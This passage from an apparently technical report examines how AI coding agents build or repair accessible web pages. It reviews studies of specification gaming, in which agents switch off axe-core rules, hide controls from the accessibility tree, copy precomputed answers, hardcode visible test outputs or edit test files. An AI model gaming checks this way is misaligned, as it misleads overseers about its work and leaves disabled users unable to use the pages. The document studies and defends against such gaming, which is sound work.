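axe.run(document, { runOnly: ['wcag2a'] })
```

The `runOnly` setting limits axe-core to the groups of rules it lists. Removing `wcag2aa` from that list turns off the contrast rule, because the contrast criterion is at level AA. Other settings turn off a single rule or exclude part of the page, such as the checkout form. The next scan reports no violations, but customers face the same barriers as before.

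Developers sometimes have good reasons for these settings. A rule may raise a known false alarm, or the fault may be in a payment widget that another company controls. So an exception alone proves little, and a reviewer needs to see the reason for it.

The simplest safeguard is to run the scan again with a configuration that the agent can't edit. Axe-core's full results also list the rules that passed and the rules that didn't apply, so a sudden drop in the number of rules listed shows that the configuration has changed, even to somebody who hasn't read it.

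Researchers have shown only that this pattern is possible with accessibility checkers. Huang, Oyelayo and their colleagues couldn't have observed it in their repair experiments because they ran the scoring checker outside the model's control.

### The accessiBe settlement

Companies sold automatic accessibility repair before coding agents existed. One product, accessiBe's accessWidget, is an overlay, a script that a site owner adds to a page to alter it in the visitor's browser. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a case alleging that accessiBe had made false, misleading or unsupported claims that the widget could make any website comply with WCAG. The commission also alleged that the company had presented reviews as independent without disclosing its links to the reviewers.

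accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The order, which became final in April 2025, bars it from claiming that its automated products make websites WCAG-compliant unless it has evidence. It can go on selling the widget. The case was about what accessiBe told its customers, and the commission didn't accuse it of designing the widget to fool a checker. The warning for buyers of automated repair is more basic: they should ask for evidence of conformance that doesn't come from the tool itself.

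### Asking a model for accessible code can make it worse

Suh and Malek rebuilt parts of ten open-source websites with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. For each block of interface code, one copy of a model wrote a summary and another copy wrote new code from the summary, without seeing the original. They then scanned the new pages with IBM's checker and QualWeb. The table gives the average share of elements that had a violation, out of all the elements that could have had one.

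| How the code was written | GPT-4o, IBM | Qwen, IBM | GPT-4o, QualWeb | Qwen, QualWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people (the original sites) | 42.5% | 42.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Prompt without accessibility | 34.7% | 34.8% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Prompt asking for accessible code | 38.6% | 37.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Prompt with right and wrong examples | 44.9% | 44.4% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Model asked to review its own code | 38.1% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 12.2% |
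| FeedA11y | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 10.7% |

Both models did better than the human programmers when the prompt didn't mention accessibility. GPT-4o made about half as many contrast errors and over 70% fewer errors in text alternatives, but it made more errors than people in naming graphics and frames. Both models had trouble with ARIA.

The three kinds of accessibility prompt gave worse results than the plain prompt in eleven of twelve comparisons. Suh and Malek explain that the models applied accessibility attributes too widely, including where these conflicted with the existing code. They don't report how many ARIA attributes each prompt added, so their figures can't show how much this overuse contributed to the worse results.

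The paper's own method, FeedA11y, starts with the plain prompt. A second model then writes a report on the code, using one checker's rules, and the first model repairs only the faults in that report, for up to three rounds. The other checker, held out from the repairs, scores the result. When IBM's checker did the scoring, FeedA11y beat the plain prompt with both models. When QualWeb did, FeedA11y helped Qwen slightly but made GPT-4o slightly worse, with more faults in link titles and lists of links. But both checkers are automated, so a repair that wrongly passes one may wrongly pass the other too.

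The models are old and the differences on QualWeb are small, but an experiment by Huang and colleagues with a newer model, o4-mini, had a similar result. Without WCAG guidance, their repair system reduced violations by 75% and created 194 new ones. With guidance for every repair, it reduced violations by only 59% and created 498 new ones. It did best when the model first decided whether it needed guidance, reducing violations by 78% and creating 172 new ones. Huq and colleagues' later agents did improve on average with general instructions, but they could also run checks on the finished site and correct the problems they found, which the prompts in Suh and Malek's experiment didn't allow.

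### What repair studies count as success

Published success rates for language models that repair accessibility problems range from 2% to almost 90%, and much of the gap comes from differing definitions of success.

| Study | What the models repaired | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 60 web projects with 8,886 violations | Fewer violations in IBM's checker | Down 76.8%, with 679 new violations |
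| Oyelayo and colleagues | 308 saved pages | Fewer violations in axe-core | 80.2% of pages improved; 25.7% had none left |
| Wanscher and colleagues | Style sheets of 20 live sites, in 100 trials | A person's count of faults on 18 measures | 24 improved, 20 got worse |
| Tschoner (2025), in *A11y-Bench* | 51 real bugs from three component libraries | The project's own tests | 1 resolved |

Tschoner's result provides the least evidence about the patterns in this section, though it looks the most damning. The three open-weight models made no edit in 54.3% of attempts. They followed a fixed procedure that let them search for the faulty files only once, and they often chose the wrong ones. Some of the tests also accept only output that matches a reference exactly, so they may reject a valid repair. An agent that can explore a project and run its tests would probably do much better.

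Wanscher and colleagues tested small models that run on a home computer. The models tended to fix typography but break properties that can only be judged by seeing the page. They introduced new faults, if anything, more often on the ten sites chosen for good accessibility than on the ten with many violations. This is a reason to include accessible pages when testing a repair agent, since inaccessible pages have fewer working features for it to break.

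The studies differ on whether further attempts help. In Oyelayo and colleagues' experiment, 67% of pages passed validation on the first attempt and 2% on the second, while the remaining 31% failed all three attempts. Huang and colleagues gave their system the checker's new findings after each round, and the reduction in violations rose from 75% to 87% over three rounds. The quality of the feedback may explain the difference. Oyelayo and colleagues suggest that naming the exact element at fault might have worked better than their general messages.

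Huang and colleagues' manual check is the best evidence that most repairs are real. After setting aside the checker's false alarms, they judged that the final versions had resolved 88.6% of 2,433 violations, close to the checker's figure. They were judging their own system, but developers of other projects had also merged 61 of its patches. They also found six new faults that the checker had missed. Five came from contrast repairs that changed colours used to show a control's state, for example when the pointer is over it. A person with low vision may find the new text easier to read but lose the cue that shows which item is active.

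None of these four studies reports testing the repaired pages with disabled people. This is common in the field, according to *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026), a review of research published up to November 2025. Huq and colleagues' work with blind testers is an exception.

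## Telling gaming from inherited habits and neglect

An agent's work can pass a check and still exclude people for any of three reasons. The agent may have exploited the check, that is, done something because the check rewarded it. It may have repeated a habit from the human-written pages and code in its training data. Or it may have focused on the qualities the check scores and neglected the rest. All three can produce specification gaming, but they need different remedies.

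A good first step is to ask whether the fault helped the page pass. The checkout page's clickable `div` didn't, because a native button would have done just as well in a functional test, a screenshot review or a scan. That counts against exploitation. The `div` didn't save effort either, since a `button` takes no more code, so an inherited habit is the most likely cause. By contrast, hiding a payment button from both the accessibility tree and the Tab key clears an error from the report but helps no customer, which points to exploitation. A calendar that works only with a mouse suggests neglect, because keyboard support takes real work that a mouse-driven test doesn't reward, though many human-made calendars have the same fault.

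### What each explanation predicts

A single page rarely shows whether the cause is gaming, inherited habits or neglect. The three explanations differ more clearly in what they predict will happen when a team hides the check, changes it or lets the agent optimise harder against it.

| | Exploiting the check | Inherited habits | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't see the check | The trick becomes rarer, unless training has already made it a habit | No change | Little change, unless the agent expects an unknown check and spreads its effort more widely |
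| The team changes the check | The old trick stops paying and disappears, and a new one may replace it | The fault persists until the agent gets new feedback or examples | Whatever the new check scores improves, perhaps at the expense of something else |
| The agent optimises harder | The visible score rises while held-out results stay flat or fall | Unscored faults stay about as common as before | Unscored qualities get worse as effort moves away from them |
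| Remedy | Close the loophole and penalise known tricks | Supply accessible components, examples and training data | Score the missing quality, or forbid changes that make it worse |

A remedy that doesn't match the cause can achieve nothing. A library of accessible components will replace inherited `div` buttons, but an agent that exploits a scan can hide a good component from it as easily as a bad one. Locking the scan's configuration file stops an agent from switching off rules but doesn't change inherited markup. Adding a keyboard test to the reward corrects neglect, but gives an exploiting agent another test to get around.

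### An inaccessible web to learn from

Every year WebAIM, the organisation behind the WAVE checker, scans the home pages of the top million websites. The share with detectable WCAG failures fell from 98.1% in 2020 to 94.8% in 2025, then rose to 95.9% in 2026, according to *this still not for everyone*. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* gives an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier. The same six kinds of error have been the most common since the surveys began in 2019.

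Nearly every human-built home page fails accessibility scans, and a model that learned from such pages could produce inaccessible pages even with no check to exploit. A failed scan of an AI-built page is therefore no evidence that the model exploited a check.

Home pages are only a rough guide to what a model has learned, because models also learn from software repositories, tutorials and later rounds of training. Models also do not copy human faults in proportion. In Suh and Malek's tests, GPT-4o did better than human programmers on contrast but worse on naming graphics and frames.

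In 2026, the survey found an average of 59.1 errors on home pages that used ARIA, 41% more than the average of 42 on pages without it. This difference doesn't show that ARIA caused the extra errors. Pages with menus, pop-ups and tabs tend to use more ARIA, and they also have more elements that can go wrong. Developers may also add ARIA to pages because they already have problems, and only pages that use ARIA can have errors in how it is used.

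Page size alone could explain the whole difference in errors between pages with ARIA and pages without it. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 1,437 elements per page, or one error for every 25.6 elements. Suppose errors occur at that rate whether or not a page uses ARIA, and take two invented sizes, 1,514 elements for the average page with ARIA and 1,076 for the average page without it. The two groups would then average 59.1 and 42 errors. A fair comparison would have to rule out this effect of page size.

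The gap in errors between pages with and without ARIA also varies too much from year to year to be a simple effect of ARIA. Readers commenting on WebAIM's blog quote its reports as finding 41% more errors on pages with ARIA in 2021 and 70% more in 2022. Orosa reports in *94.8% of Home Pages Fail WCAG* that pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors in the 2025 survey, more than double the figure for the rest. Between 2025 and 2026, the average for pages with ARIA barely changed, while the average for pages without it rose from under 29 to 42. A change in the kinds of page in each group could explain this. Comparing pages of similar size and function, or adding and removing ARIA on the same page, would give better evidence.

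Page size also affects the overall trend. Priority Pixels reports that the number of elements on the average page rose by 22.5% in a year, about twice as fast as the number of errors, so the average page had more errors but fewer per element. Comparisons of AI-built and human-built pages should also account for page size.

### When the score leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when it is harmful to optimise a score that omits something people care about. The model describes the world by *L* attributes, which for a web page might be its looks, its function and its non-visual access. People's utility *U* rises with every attribute. A constraint *C*, which also rises with every attribute, limits the possible combinations, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value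 it can take. The agent's score depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the agent keeps raising that score for as long as it can.

They prove in their first theorem that if the agent's work settles at a final state, every unscored attribute ends up at its floor. If an unscored attribute were above its floor, the agent could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and putting the freed resources into a scored one, so the state wouldn't be final.

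A toy case shows the effect. An agent has 9 units of effort to divide among looks, function and non-visual access, and the page's true value is

√looks + √function + √access

Because of the square roots, each extra unit spent on an attribute adds less than the one before, so the best division is 3 units each, with a true value of 3√3 ≈ 5.20. Suppose the score counts only looks and function. The even division scores 2√3 ≈ 3.46, but the agent can split the 3 units from access evenly between the other two and score 2√4.5 ≈ 4.24, which is 22% higher. Access then contributes nothing, so the true value is also 4.24, which is 18% lower than under the even division.

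The harm may appear only late in the process. Suppose the agent starts with a rough draft that took 1 unit of effort on each attribute.

| Stage | Looks | Function | Access | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Remaining effort spent on scored attributes | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Effort moved out of access as well | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

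The score and the true value both rise from the first row to the second, so a team that compared them at that point would conclude that the score was working. But they move in opposite directions from the second row to the third.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem concerns unlimited losses of utility. It requires that, for any chosen level of utility, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. They show that this holds if utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero, without ever rising, as an attribute grows. When the set is compact, the agent will end up at or below any given level of utility, however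 low, if the minimum value of an unscored attribute is low enough.

The toy case illustrates only the first theorem. Access can't fall below zero, so the loss can't exceed 0.95. Real pages can do more harm than denying access, for example if an imitation Pay button takes a payment the customer didn't intend.

Both theorems assume that the attributes compete for something scarce. That is doubtful for the Pay control, because using a native button doesn't make the page look or work worse. An agent has no reason to remove accessibility that doesn't compete with the scored attributes, so the level of accessibility will probably stay where the model's habits set it. The assumption is more plausible for a calendar's keyboard behaviour, or for time spent testing. Such a trade-off may also explain the features lost in Huq and colleagues' experiment.

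One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse is to forbid the agent from changing any unscored attribute. Every gain in a suitably designed score is then a real gain. In the toy case, the agent would stop at the second row, with a true value of 5.00. A shop could apply this by rejecting any edit that makes keyboard access worse. But this only preserves access at its existing level, which may be poor, and somebody still has to measure it.

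The other remedy is to revise the score periodically to include the attributes where extra effort currently does the most good. In the second row of the table, one more unit on access would add 0.41 to the true value and one more on looks would add 0.24, so access should enter the score next. The guarantee holds only for small changes from the current state, and it assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources.

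Some real rewards leave out accessibility. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) describes a judge that scores generated web pages against a checklist averaging 25.9 items. The checklist's six categories are functional (37.7% of items), content, visual, layout, user experience and technical. None is dedicated to accessibility, though individual items may touch on it. A later version of the judge operates the page in a browser. Its planning program uses the accessibility tree to help choose what to click or type, but the judge then scores sampled frames of the recording together with the source code. The system therefore already has the tree, but the published method doesn't use it to judge whether a screen-reader user could operate the page.

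### Coding agents that exploit their tests

Evidence of exploitation comes mostly from tasks unrelated to accessibility. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, a task file was empty, and the model could pass a loose automatic check by inventing an answer. They compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The exploit rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

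This fits the prediction that harder optimisation brings more exploitation, but some of the rise may reflect greater ability, because the untrained models sometimes got too little done in the more complicated settings to have any chance of exploiting them. More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. All six models compared exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three cases the margins of error overlapped.

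One setting includes a comparison that would be useful in accessibility research. The model works as an email assistant and decides whether the user should read a message recommending a rival email assistant. The researchers also tested a message recommending a new assistant that would not replace the model, because it was for Slack, a workplace chat program. They measured exploitation as how much more often the model told the user to ignore the first message than the second, so a general habit of dismissing recommendations would cancel out. Similarly, a team could measure how often an agent hides controls when a scan is present and subtract how often it does so when there is no scan.

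In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested the effect of closing loopholes. In one task that required searching a large log, OpenAI's o3 found a file containing the precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 did the search itself. Across the benchmark, changes of this kind cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. Closing loopholes wouldn't reduce inherited faults in this way, since removing an answer file doesn't change how an agent habitually writes a button.

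Thaman also compared two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, exploited 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Their training after the base stage also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference.

The most detailed taxonomy comes from the Qwen Team, which reviewed a model's attempts to repair software and sorted suspicious behaviour into seven types. Overall, 59.99% of the attempts passed their tests. The last column gives a possible equivalent in accessibility work, which the team didn't study.

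| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of these that passed | Possible accessibility equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching the finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% | Downloading the project's own later repair |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% | Searching for the original bug report |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | Finding an old accessible version to copy |
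| Reasoning about the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% | Choosing a repair by guessing which checker will run |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | Naming only the controls that the test looks for |
| Changing the expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | Editing a stored copy of the correct accessibility tree |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.25% | 41.47% | Switching off a scan's rules |

Some of these behaviours can be legitimate, since programmers often read a project's history. Only the first two were associated with above-average success. The Qwen Team suggests that earlier precautions had reduced the benefit of the other five. Alternatively, agents may turn to shortcuts on hard tasks, which they would often fail anyway.

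The team then penalised such behaviour during training. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results depend on the monitor that supplied the penalty, so attempts that passed using a shortcut it doesn't recognise count as passing without one.

The Qwen Team also saw exploitation in web design. When the judge looked only at code and static screenshots, models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer CSS and JavaScript. The judge that operated the page didn't reward this. But a judge that clicks can still approve a page that nobody can use from the keyboard, so models can still neglect keyboard users after this exploit is removed.

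### What a gap between visible and held-out tests means

A held-out check gives the agent nothing to aim at, so comparing it with the visible checks is a natural way to look for exploitation. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. They then ran held-out tests and calculated

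Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so the held-out tests add no new requirements.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with task size. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of results exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

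One of the large gaps came from an obvious exploit. An agent asked to write a compiler, which translates source code into computer instructions, instead built a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it selected the table. A team that lets an agent make many attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one can select an exploit in the same way, even if most of the attempts are genuine.

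Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built parts that worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Stronger models also had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores. Lack of skill is therefore probably the main cause of the gap, since exploitation might be expected to widen it as models got better at finding loopholes. Making the visible tests more like the held-out ones cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

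Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't by itself prove exploitation. In one task, a model had to write a function that calculates a total from a list of numbers. Its code returned 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], the two answers in the visible tests, and 0 for everything else. In another task, the same model wrote a general method for rearranging a list but left out the step that sets the first number to 1. That code also passed the visible tests, but it failed hidden ones because of an ordinary bug. The researchers therefore had a language model check the code for signs of copied answers, and its verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with people's.

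Accessibility needs two further precautions. The first is to check whether the request included it. If the request lists only features, a held-out screen-reader test adds a new requirement, and failing it shows an omission in the request as much as a fault in the agent. The gap between functional and accessibility results in Huq and colleagues' experiment is of this kind. Using Δ as Zhao and colleagues do requires a request that states that customers must be able to pay by keyboard and with a screen reader.

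The second precaution is needed because honest repairs can widen the gap. Suppose 20 of 100 checkout pages pass a scan and 40 let a customer pay by keyboard. An agent properly corrects every contrast error, which raises the number passing the scan to 95 but leaves the keyboard figure at 40, because the two tests measure different faults. Δ rises from −20 points to 55, even though the agent did not game the scan.

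A held-out check is more informative when it tests the same requirement as the visible one in a different way. If the scan checks whether a button has a name, the held-out check can test whether someone who hears only the name knows what the button does. If the scan looks for unnamed controls in the accessibility tree, the held-out check can look for controls that have disappeared from it. Failing the held-out check after passing the visible one could still be an honest mistake, but it can no longer happen just because the repairs addressed a different requirement.

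### Exploitation can be an inherited habit too

Khalifa and colleagues also found that the causes can overlap. In their experiment, a model receives several numbers and must combine them to reach a target. It can also edit the file that tests its answer, so it can earn the reward without solving the puzzle. The researchers know the right answer and can tell exactly when this happens.

Researchers trained eight small open-weight models with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the training, but first gave models about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Several models that had not learned to cheat before now began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. When the researchers removed the cheating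 examples first, that model's cheating stayed near zero.

The cheating models had inherited the trick, and the reward then made it common. The same could happen with accessibility if a developer trains a model on repairs selected by a scan. Any repair that cleared an error by hiding the control would pass the scan, and the model could learn it as a normal way to fix a page. Checking the examples once with a better test before training might then do more good than improving the reward afterwards.

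### An experiment that would separate the three causes

None of the studies described so far separates exploitation, inheritance and neglect for accessibility. Khalifa and colleagues' design suggests how to do it, because they varied the examples and the reinforcement learning separately:

1. Train two copies of one model on the same collection of websites. One copy gets the sites as people wrote them, and the other gets versions with the accessibility faults repaired.
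2. Continue training each copy with one of three rewards: functional tests and screenshots; the same plus an automated scan; or all of these plus a keyboard test. Save the model at several points along the way.
3. Give every saved model the same new tasks, with requests that explicitly require keyboard and screen-reader access.
4. Measure the results with held-out checks, including whether a customer can complete a purchase by keyboard, and have blind people test a sample.
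5. Have reviewers who don't know which model built a page count the changes that improve the scan result without helping any user.

If inherited habits are the main cause, the copy that learned from repaired sites should do much better under every reward. If neglect is a cause, keyboard access should get worse during training with the first reward, and the keyboard test should prevent this. If exploitation is a cause, useless changes should appear mainly when the scan is part of the reward and become more common as training continues. All three effects could appear together, and the experiment would then show how large each one is.

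The experiment would need about 95 pages per condition, or 570 for all six combinations of examples and reward, to detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of pages that work by keyboard. This estimate uses the earlier formula for A/B tests. The pages should come from many tasks, since repeated attempts at one task tend to share the same faults.

A team that can't train models can run a smaller version with a finished agent. It can give the agent the same tasks with the scan visible or hidden, with or without a library of accessible components, and with a short or long time limit. A trick that appears only when the scan is visible points to exploitation, and a large improvement from the library points to habit. If extra time helps most, the agent was probably leaving out work it could do. But the smaller version can't show where a habit came from, because a model may have picked it up from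 human code or an earlier reward that ignored accessibility.

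## Testing with agents, screen readers and people who use them

The most direct test of the shop's checkout is to try to buy something without a mouse, and then without looking at the screen. The table lists four ways to do this, from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | Faults it adds | Faults it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the purchase by keyboard alone | Controls that Tab skips, keys that do nothing, focus that gets lost or stuck | Missing names and roles, because a sighted tester reads the label on the screen |
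| Complete it from the accessibility tree, without the picture | Missing or useless names, wrong roles, hidden controls | Keys that do nothing, and changes the screen reader never announces |
| Run a real screen reader and compare its speech with the screen | Silent updates, repetition, a confusing order | How a regular user searches a page, and how much effort the task takes them |
| Have people who rely on assistive technology do the task | Barriers that nobody on the team thought of, and whether a known fault stops people or only slows them down | Barriers that these particular people don't happen to meet |

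Running the cheaper tests first also saves the people in the last row from spending time on problems those tests would catch. A shop can learn that its Pay button isn't in the Tab order, for example, without recruiting a blind customer.

### Paying by keyboard alone

The tester opens a product page and tries to place an order using only Tab, Shift+Tab, Enter, Space, Escape and the arrow keys. On the original checkout, the test takes a few minutes and fails at the Pay `div`. It also reveals the imitation button that doesn't respond to Enter and the delivery options that don't respond to the arrow keys.

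*Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a similar test that British government auditors run on public-sector websites. They tab through each page to check that they can reach and leave every control, that the focus is visible and moves in a sensible order, and that nothing unexpected happens. They then look at the page at 200% and 400% zoom. In these quick audits, which covered 1,151 sites between January 2022 and September 2024, auditors found keyboard failures on 63.6% of sites and focus that users couldn't see on 76.3%. Axe-core almost never found either kind of fault in Deque's data.

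Software can do part of this work. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that presses keys at random and checks the results against fixed rules, without using a language model. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must follow what. One rule requires the focus to move inside a dialog when a key press opens it. On one test site, pressing Space on "Add to List" opened a dialog but left the focus on the page behind it. On another, pressing Enter reduced a quantity from two to one, and the focus then jumped back to the top level of the page, so the user lost their place.

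Ge and colleagues tried the program on 31 copies of popular sites that a coding agent had generated. Two of the researchers checked all 309 of its reports by hand and confirmed 274 (88.7%). On the same sites, axe-core made 18 reports, 17 of them correct.

Because the key presses are random, a second run finds different faults. Three runs produced 274, 269 and 257 confirmed failures, but together they produced 424 different ones, so no single run found even two thirds of the total. These figures also give a rough idea of what all three missed. Suppose there are *N* failures and each run finds any one of them with probability *p*. Then

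3*Np* = 274 + 269 + 257 = 800 and *N*[1 − (1 − *p*)³] = 424

which gives *p* ≈ 0.58 and *N* ≈ 457, so about 33 failures remain. The true number is probably higher, because a failure that appears only after several steps has a lower chance of turning up than the others. The estimate also leaves out failures that no rule describes.

### Working from the accessibility tree

Next, the team exports the accessibility tree as text, gives it to a language model or somebody who hasn't seen the page, and asks which item they would activate to pay. In the original checkout, they find "Pay £42.00" listed as plain text, but in the version that hid its payment button from assistive technology, the button isn't listed at all.

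But the imitation Pay button passes, because its entry in the tree is correct. Results from Mishra and colleagues suggest that reading the tree without operating the page can miss keyboard failures. They gave a vision-language model a screenshot and the accessibility tree of each page in their sample, but no way to operate the page. It found all 17 failures of the criterion on names, roles and values, but none of the eight keyboard failures and neither of the two keyboard traps, where the focus can enter a control but not leave it. The team's agents, which could press keys, found seven of the eight keyboard failures and both traps. Because the non-interactive model also had the screenshot, an evaluator with only the tree might do worse on some of the other criteria.

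The tree is useful for judging whether names mean anything. In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) had three language models generate 300 web interfaces and then judge the HTML. The models flagged 541 cases in which a label or description existed but conveyed too little. Just over half were buttons such as "Submit" with no context or links such as "Read more", and a fifth were poor text alternatives. This is some evidence that AI-written pages contain the meaningless descriptions that a simple rule accepts, though the count depends on how accurately the models judged.

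### Comparing what the screen reader announces with the screen

Most screen readers can show or log their speech as text, so a sighted developer can compare it with the page. This is most useful just after an action. Suppose a customer selects Express delivery and the total on the screen changes from £42 to £47, but the screen reader says only "Express, radio button, checked". A tester who checks only the screen or only the speech may not notice anything wrong, and the customer then pays £5 more than they expected.

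*ScreenAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated the comparison for Android apps. It moves through a screen with TalkBack, Android's screen reader, and passes the transcript and a description of the screen to the language model GPT-4o, which lists the errors. Six accessibility experts, one of them blind, independently examined 14 app screens and found 163 errors. ScreenAudit found 69.2% of them, and 71.3% of its reports were correct. A widely used rule-based checker found 31.3% of them.

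The team first had to modify TalkBack, which took about three seconds per element because it spoke everything aloud. The modified version took 0.15 seconds. They also standardized the settings, because a developer may have turned off hints such as "double-tap to activate", and the model would then report every hint as missing. Settings can affect manual tests in the same way, so testers should record them with the results.

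ScreenAudit checks what a screen reader announces on a screen but doesn't activate anything. *TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does. A model looks at a screenshot and writes a small task for each visible control. An agent then attempts each task through a modified screen reader, without seeing the screen, and another model looks for faults in the record. On 54 app screens, the system found 48 of 78 faults that appear only during use, while existing checkers found between 4 and 20. On one screen, a map showed so many aeroplanes, each of which took the focus, that a user could hardly reach the main menu. Checking the aeroplanes' names could miss this fault, since every one might have been named properly.

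The system can test only the controls it writes tasks for. In a separate trial, it produced 69.4% of the tasks that crowd workers had listed for a set of screens.

Sighted developers who run a screen reader themselves can still miss problems, because they already know where the Pay button is. They may also be unskilled with the program. In an Android course whose coursework the ScreenAudit team analysed, students had trouble setting up TalkBack and navigating with its gestures, even after lectures on accessibility.

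### How well model auditors do

*InterA11y*, mostly by the same researchers, describes the strongest of these systems. It gives a language model detailed instructions for ten WCAG criteria, along with 46 tools that inspect the page, press keys and record the output of a simulated screen reader. Of 197 elements from 54 saved web pages, accessibility experts and the researchers labelled 107 as faulty. Averaged over four models, the system found 79.0% of the faults, and 93.1% of the faults it reported were real.

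| Auditor | What it was compared with | Faults found | Reports that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenAudit | 163 errors that experts found on 14 app screens | 69% | 71% |
| TaskAudit | 78 interaction errors on 54 app screens | 62% | 57%, in Ge and colleagues' version for the web |
| Mishra and colleagues' agents | 78 failures in expert audits of 24 pages | 86% | 56% |
| InterA11y | 197 labelled elements from 54 pages | 79% | 93% |
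| Calò and colleagues' judges | 721 planted faults | 80–92% | Not measured |
| A11yLTLNav (no language model) | The researchers' review of its reports | Not measured | 89% |

Each team tested its own system, and the figures measure different things. An element, for example, is a much smaller target than a whole page. The last column also depends on how common faults are in the sample. InterA11y's result implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound elements. Those false alarms made up a small share of its reports because more than half of its test elements had a fault. If only 100 of 1,000 elements were faulty, the same rates would produce 79 correct reports and 63 false ones, so only 56% of the reports would be right.

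Mishra and colleagues' figure of 56% has a different weakness. It may understate how often their agents were right, because they counted a report as wrong if the expert audit didn't mention that failure, and the auditor may not have looked for it. Of the 53 reports they counted as wrong, they marked 27 as possible real faults. If all 27 were real, the share of correct reports would rise to 78%. The researchers reviewed logs and screenshots for these, not the saved pages, so an auditor would still need to check them.

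InterA11y's performance also varied widely by kind of fault. It was nearly perfect on text alternatives and link purpose, but it found only 52.7% of keyboard and focus faults and 50% of faults involving cues and feedback, such as error messages that screen readers don't announce. The problem with the shop's Pay control is a keyboard and focus fault. A team could therefore combine an auditor like InterA11y with a rule-based keyboard explorer, which is strongest on such faults.

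In *Identifying Accessibility Data Gaps in CodeGen Models*, Gustafson tried using a language model to judge HTML written by GPT-4, but "even with a detailed rubric, the results were poor", and Gustafson went back to reviewing by hand. The article gives no figures and concerns an old model, so it's weak evidence about current ones. But newer models also seem to need more than a better rubric. When two general-purpose web agents received InterA11y's instructions without its tools, they found only 22% and 36% of the faults, and nearly a quarter of their reports were wrong. With the tools, they found 45% and 42% and made fewer false reports. The researchers traced most errors in earlier model-based checkers to missing instructions or missing evidence, and few to the model's reasoning.

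The costs are modest. With its cheapest model, InterA11y cost just under one US cent per element and criterion, and the runs averaged 109 seconds. Mishra and colleagues' agents cost an estimated $37 to $65 for 250 combinations of page and criterion. When the researchers ran the same model twice, it gave the same verdict on 241 of the 250, so the verdict on a borderline page can change between runs.

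### Why an agent's success doesn't show that a person can do it

An agent may get through the checkout in a way that no customer would. If it can send mouse clicks, the Pay `div` works for it. If it receives the whole accessibility tree, it can compare 300 items in one step, whereas a screen reader user hears them one after another. It doesn't get tired, so it will press Tab 200 times to get past the aeroplanes. It has learned from thousands of checkouts and may guess that plain text reading "Pay £42.00" is a button. Some customers will guess that too, but others will leave.

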